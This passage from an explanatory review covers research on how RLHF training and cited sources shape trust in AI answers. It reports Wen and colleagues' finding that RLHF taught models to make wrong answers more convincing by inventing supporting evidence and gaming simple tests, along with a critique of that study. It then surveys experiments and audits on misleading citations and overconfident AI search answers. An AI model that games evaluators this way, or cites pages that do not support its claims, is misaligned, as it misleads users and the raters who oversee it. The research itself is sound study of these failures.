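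| Task and scoring method | Rise in approval (points) | False-positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scoring model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scoring model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase shows that its wrong answers became more convincing, not more common. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it stuck to one answer and invented evidence that seemed to support it. The programs became harder to read but better at passing the simple tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' remaining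 errors misled people far less often.

How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is disputed. For their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the reading experiments. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The scoring model didn't receive the story at all. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write convincing answers.

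Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training that used general preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer answering model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Accuracy still didn't fall as the score rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or on how it answered.

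Wen's team said the missing information was part of the design, because people who rate answers often have limited information too. That is true of some real ratings, but few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a scoring model can't check an answer than of what RLHF usually does. A best-of-N selector often can't check answers either, although selection, unlike training, can't teach a model new errors.

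The original human ratings still show that those particular models became more misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll didn't have people judge the corrected models, so nobody has measured whether the wrong answers those models still give are also more convincing. They didn't retrain the programming model either, although the code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

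## What cited sources do to readers' trust: experiments, user votes and audits

The people who judged answers in Wen and colleagues' study could check them against a passage or run the program. Someone using an AI search engine usually sees only an answer and some links. Experiments can measure how much trust the links add, while audits of real products measure how often the linked pages support the answer.

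### Links that readers seldom check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own choosing. The answers were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed the page's web address when the reader hovered over it. Some people got pages that a Google search had matched to the answer, and others got random pages from earlier participants' questions. All citations were chosen after GPT-4 had written the answer.

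Readers rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations were clearly associated with higher ratings, but the difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance.

Answers with random citations scored about 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, but readers' reactions to the citations probably didn't cause this. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone held the mouse over it, which readers did for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Ratings for those few answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points to lower the average by 0.27, yet answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55. People who checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers any less. Different people saw the random and the valid citations, so the random group may just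 have given lower ratings. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

Ding and colleagues also report that readers trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none. They estimate the gain at only 0.13 points, and it disappeared among the citations that readers checked.

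Readers gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked, where checking meant only displaying the cited page's address. Ding and colleagues suggest that people check what they already doubt, although seeing the address might also have caused the doubt. The experiment didn't measure the effect of reading the page.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same nine Google AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, but one group saw them with links and another without. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

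Links raised the score by 0.09 points, or 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% in the smaller experiment. The effect looks almost certain in the main analysis, but that analysis too ignores that each person rated several answers. When Li and Aral repeatedly reassigned people to groups at random, a difference this large appeared about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, though small.

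Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They conclude that even invalid links increase trust. Since they altered only one link per answer, the result shows that readers overlook a single bad link. Readers might react differently to an answer full of broken links.

Two of Google's nine answers already contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation listed tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. Adding links significantly increased trust in this answer. The other faulty answer gave too narrow an age range for a vaccine booster, and adding links made no detectable difference to trust in it. Two answers are too few to generalise from, but the inflation answer is close to the case of most interest here, in which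 readers trust a flawed answer more because it has citations.

People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page and averaged about a third of a click more. The researchers counted every click on the page, including those for entering ratings, so it isn't clear how many people opened a link.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured directly whether readers accept false answers, which trust ratings don't show. The study gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three links.

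| What came with Theta's answer | Readers who agreed when it was right | Readers who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate. It is high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so some participants would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

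An explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as Cai and colleagues found with model judges. Links alone made people 6 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer and 10 points less likely to accept a wrong one. When people saw an explanation with links, the combination most products use, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw neither.

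The links in this experiment were unusually good. All were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one could often discover Theta's mistake. In a real product, a wrong answer may come from the page it cites, and a reader who opened the link would find support for the error. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might make answers look more trustworthy, but they didn't test such links.

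Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open a link in any of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. Even those who opened a link went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time. Participants chose whether to open links, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who does.

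Links also made wrong answers look better justified, although fewer people accepted those answers. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised readers' ratings of how well it had justified its wrong answers from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Readers' confidence in their own final answers to these questions also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4. So the higher trust ratings in the two earlier experiments don't necessarily mean those readers would have accepted more errors.

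Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. Readers agreed with self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with consistent ones 83% of the time. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

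If the contradictions were the cause, best-of-N sampling could remove a useful warning sign. A selector that rewards consistency would discard the draft with the Brazilian population figures and keep an equally wrong draft without them, and more people would believe it. Training had a similar effect on Wen and colleagues' reading model.

### A wrong verdict with a debate behind it

Some systems present their sources as part of a complete argument. In *Beyond Detection* (AAAI 2026), Han, Ma and colleagues built one that checks news claims by debate. One team of GPT-4o agents argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is fake, using passages that the system fetches from Wikipedia, and a panel of model judges decides. For the claim that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases germs into the air, one side cited scientific summaries about airborne droplets and the other replied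 that there was little evidence of people falling ill. The system gave the right verdict on 78% of 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had investigated in early 2025.

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge whether claims were true. Half judged claims the system had got right and half judged ones it had got wrong. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw the system's verdict with the debate and its evidence, a Snopes article, or both. The table covers the claims the system got wrong.

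| What readers saw | Readers who judged correctly: false claims the system called true | Readers who judged correctly: true claims the system called false |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| The system's wrong verdict and debate | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| The Snopes article | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 68.0% | 75.6% |

Of the readers who saw the wrong verdict and debate, 58% accepted false claims, compared with 40% of those who saw the claim alone. They also became more willing to share these claims, even though all participants could earn a bonus for correct judgements and knew that some explanations might be unreliable AI output.

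Showing readers the Snopes article alongside the debate undid the harm, but the article helped less than it did alone. For false claims, readers who saw both were right 13 percentage points less often than those who saw only the article. A publisher who adds an accurate fact-check to a persuasive mistake can therefore expect the mistake to reduce the fact-check's benefit.

The system's debates raised readers' accuracy by 17 points on false claims and 14 on true ones when the system was right, and lowered it by 18 and 17 points when it was wrong. Readers seem to have followed the system about equally far whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the transcripts gave them little help in telling good arguments from bad ones. At an overall accuracy of 78%, the system would raise readers' accuracy by about 8 points on average. It would do more harm than good only if it were right less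 than about 53% of the time, a threshold close to the 55% estimated earlier for Claude in the quiz experiment.

The experiment can't show how much the Wikipedia evidence contributed, because no group saw a bare verdict or a debate without sources. Readers may have been following the verdict and paying little attention to the rest. Each condition also had only 25 people. Han and colleagues did find that people who had read correct debates later judged 76% of new claims correctly without help, compared with 67% for people who had read none. They didn't run the same test on people who had read incorrect debates.

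### What users vote for

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from people who asked whatever they liked, whereas in experiments researchers choose the questions or the answers. Visitors to a website typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI search systems side by side, and could vote for the better one. The site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

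The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which works like the chess-style ratings of Khan and colleagues' debaters. With one feature of the answers added, it takes this form:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two systems, x is the difference between the answers in the feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The researchers put the differences on a common scale so that they could compare features. If two systems are equally strong, an advantage of one unit gives these chances of winning:

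| Feature in which the answer has the advantage | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Answers with more irrelevant citations won about as often as answers with more supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues found no clear effect for citations that contradicted the claim. A model sorted the citations into these three groups for about 800 conversations, so these results rest on far fewer votes than the result for citation count.

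Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, and in others the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A user would often have to read the claim and the page closely to notice the mismatch. Answers with such citations may also have had other qualities that users like, such as broader coverage. The study can't rule this out because nobody added or removed citations at random.

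Some other results suggest that users don't simply count links. Systems that reasoned before answering cited fewer sources than similar systems that didn't, yet the three systems with the most wins all reasoned. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer wins, and citing technology sites, blogs and social media with slightly more. One losing answer used Wikipedia for a question about sports news, while the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

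Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chatbot site, hiding the links so that users couldn't see any citations. Overall the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. For factual questions, however, users preferred the version with search, so retrieval can make an answer more appealing through its content alone.

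A vote shows which of two answers a person prefers, not whether they believe either one. Suppose two systems both tell a gardener, wrongly, that glyphosate is safe for lawns, and one adds six links. The gardener may vote for the answer with links and believe both, or neither. Someone may also vote for an answer because it is clearer or more complete while doubting its main claim. The researchers don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. When experts voted on 100 of the same comparisons, their votes matched the original users' 68% of the time, excluding ties.

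User votes also matter because developers often train scoring models on human preferences. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data this way, possibly combined with checks of factual accuracy. A selector trained on these votes alone would probably prefer drafts with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the claims. Best-of-N sampling would then make weakly sourced answers more common without anyone intending it.

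Both the votes and the experiments indicate that readers often respond to links without checking whether they fit the text. Voters favored answers with more citations, but Ding and colleagues found no gain from five citations over one. The number of citations may be easier to notice when two answers appear side by side, or the answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

### How often the links support the text

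In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links helped people catch errors because the linked pages were accurate and relevant. Audits test whether the links in real products are as good. As early as 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations in AI search engines.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine configurations of public AI search engines and research agents in August 2025. They split each answer into separate statements and had GPT-5 check whether each listed page supported each statement, which took about 80,000 checks. Two especially relevant measures are the share of relevant statements that no listed page supports and the share of citations that lead to a page supporting the sentence.

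| System | Statements without support from any listed page | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The two measures can diverge because a system's citations may be accurate but few. You.com's research agent had fairly accurate citations, but most of its relevant statements had no support. It also listed an average of 57 pages per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. Such a long list can look like thorough research even if the system drew little from it.

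GPT-5's research agent did far better than the same model with ordinary web search, so more searching can improve support. But the other research agents were also built to search at length, and most of their relevant statements still had no support.

These percentages are only approximate. GPT-5's decisions about support correlated at 0.62 with those of human checkers on a sample of 100. The researchers couldn't open about 15% of the pages, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. For Gemini, the paper gives a citation accuracy of 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The figures for Perplexity are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. That could happen if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the audit classed as irrelevant.

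Venkit and colleagues checked whether the cited sources supported the statements in the answers, but not whether the statements were true. An unsupported statement may still be correct, because the model can draw on what it learned in training.

An audit by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, did check both. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how the company ran questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, through Google. GPT-5 judged whether each AI Overview was correct, and one of Oumi's own models judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. For 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3 in early 2026, the results were as follows:

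- 39% were correct and had support for every claim.
- 52% were correct but made at least one unsupported claim.
- 9% were wrong.

The cited sources supported about 67% of the individual claims overall, about 68% of those in correct overviews and roughly half of those in wrong ones. A reader who opened a link under a wrong overview could therefore easily find a passage that agreed with the text, and might be more convinced as a result.

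Oumi also compared overviews written by Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 for the same 158 questions and found that the newer ones were right more often but harder to verify. The share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while the share that were correct but included an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* presents the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all the overviews. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. With only 158 questions, the size of the change is uncertain.

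According to The Decoder, Google responded that the study had "serious holes". A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble the questions people usually ask. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about ordinary questions. The Miami Herald reported Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate depends on ordinary searches producing errors about as often as SimpleQA questions, and they may well produce fewer.

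Oumi's measure of support could also make the overviews look worse than they are. It compared each claim with the passage the link pointed to, so a claim could count as unsupported even if the rest of the page backed it. People who checked the model's decisions found few errors, but they checked its decisions on only 25 of the accurate overviews, and Oumi has a commercial interest in the tool.

### How confident the answers sound

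Venkit and colleagues also had a model rate how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5, but only for debate questions such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. They called an answer overconfident if it received a 5 and presented only one side. Perplexity's ordinary search mode sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers to these questions, and over 83% of its answers were one-sided. Research agents gave overconfident answers less often, at rates between 0% and 20%, but most of their answers were still one-sided.

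Debate questions have no agreed answer, so these ratings don't show how confident the systems sound when they are wrong. Oumi knew which overviews were wrong but didn't rate their tone. Neither audit therefore shows whether a reader could recognise a mistake by how cautiously it is worded.

Readers seem to notice doubt when a system displays it clearly. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral highlighted statements in orange if they found conflicting evidence online, and in some versions also highlighted well-supported statements in green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, a difference nearly four times as large as the effect of adding links. However, Li and Aral checked the statements themselves, while a search engine would have to identify the doubtful ones automatically.
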